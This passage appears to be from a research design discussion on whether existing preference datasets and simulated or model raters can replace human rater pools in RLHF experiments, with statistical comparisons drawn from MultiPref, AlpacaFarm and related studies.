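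### What existing data and simulated raters can replace

Existing datasets could supply the study's training data. In MultiPref, experts and crowdworkers judged the same pairs of answers, and in part of Community Alignment, people from five countries judged the same pairs. Researchers could train a reward model and a policy on each group's choices. PRISM is less suitable because it has only one rater per prompt. People from each group would still have to judge the new answers that the trained policies produce. Most of the prompts in these datasets also have no single correct answer, so the experiment would measure raters' preferences rather than their errors.

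Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, has already compared MultiPref's experts and crowdworkers. On the 2,885 pairs where both experts agreed with each other and both crowdworkers did too, the two groups named opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Jha considers this a large divergence, but inconsistency alone could produce it. Suppose all four raters share a favourite in every pair and each picks it 80% of the time. Two experts who agree and two crowdworkers who agree will then name opposite winners in

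$$\frac{2 \times 0.64 \times 0.04}{0.68^2} \approx 11\%$$

of cases, although the groups have identical tastes. A fairer test would compare how often one expert agrees with one crowdworker and how often two raters of the same kind agree, which MultiPref allows.

The same problem affects an older figure. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* reports that, in comparisons of four texts, its researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time but with their hired raters only 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on summaries. Random guessing would produce 25% agreement. The hired raters may have had different standards or may just have been less consistent.

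A study that compares only the overall ranking of models could miss a real difference between pools. Jha found that experts and crowdworkers ranked MultiPref's six models identically, but changing the pool moved the models' win rates by up to 2.8 points. Jha estimates that with ten models spread over the same range, there would be an 86% chance of at least one changing places.

Researchers could rehearse the study with simulated raters to choose the training settings and test the analysis before paying anyone. In *AlpacaFarm*, the rankings of training methods were almost the same with simulated and human raters (a correlation of 0.98). A similar rehearsal could use one reward model to guide the answers and another to score them, as *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) does with reward models trained on different preference data.

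But a policy trained on simulated ratings may appeal only to simulated raters. In *AlpacaFarm*, training on simulated ratings raised a policy's win rate against Davinci003 from 36.7% to 46.8% when simulated raters judged, but did not raise it when crowdworkers judged. Treating the two groups as separate pools gives a transfer ratio of about zero, although with 805 questions per test the true ratio could be as high as roughly a third. This is one of the few published results that allow such a calculation, and it measures raters' preferences rather than their errors.

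Model judges may also pick a winner where people call a tie. In a small test from *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), a majority of four model judges preferred a trained policy to its starting model in 63.3% of cases, while a majority of human judges did so in 50.7%. Leaving out ties, the trained policy won 83% of the time with the models and 85% with the people. Both kinds of judge agreed about which policy was better, but a study that relied on the models would have overestimated how often people notice the difference.

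A study also cannot replace two human pools with one model judge. All three model judges that Jha tested agreed more often with MultiPref's crowdworkers than with its experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. Instructing a model to answer as an expert would only produce a prediction of experts' judgments, which the study would still need real experts to check.
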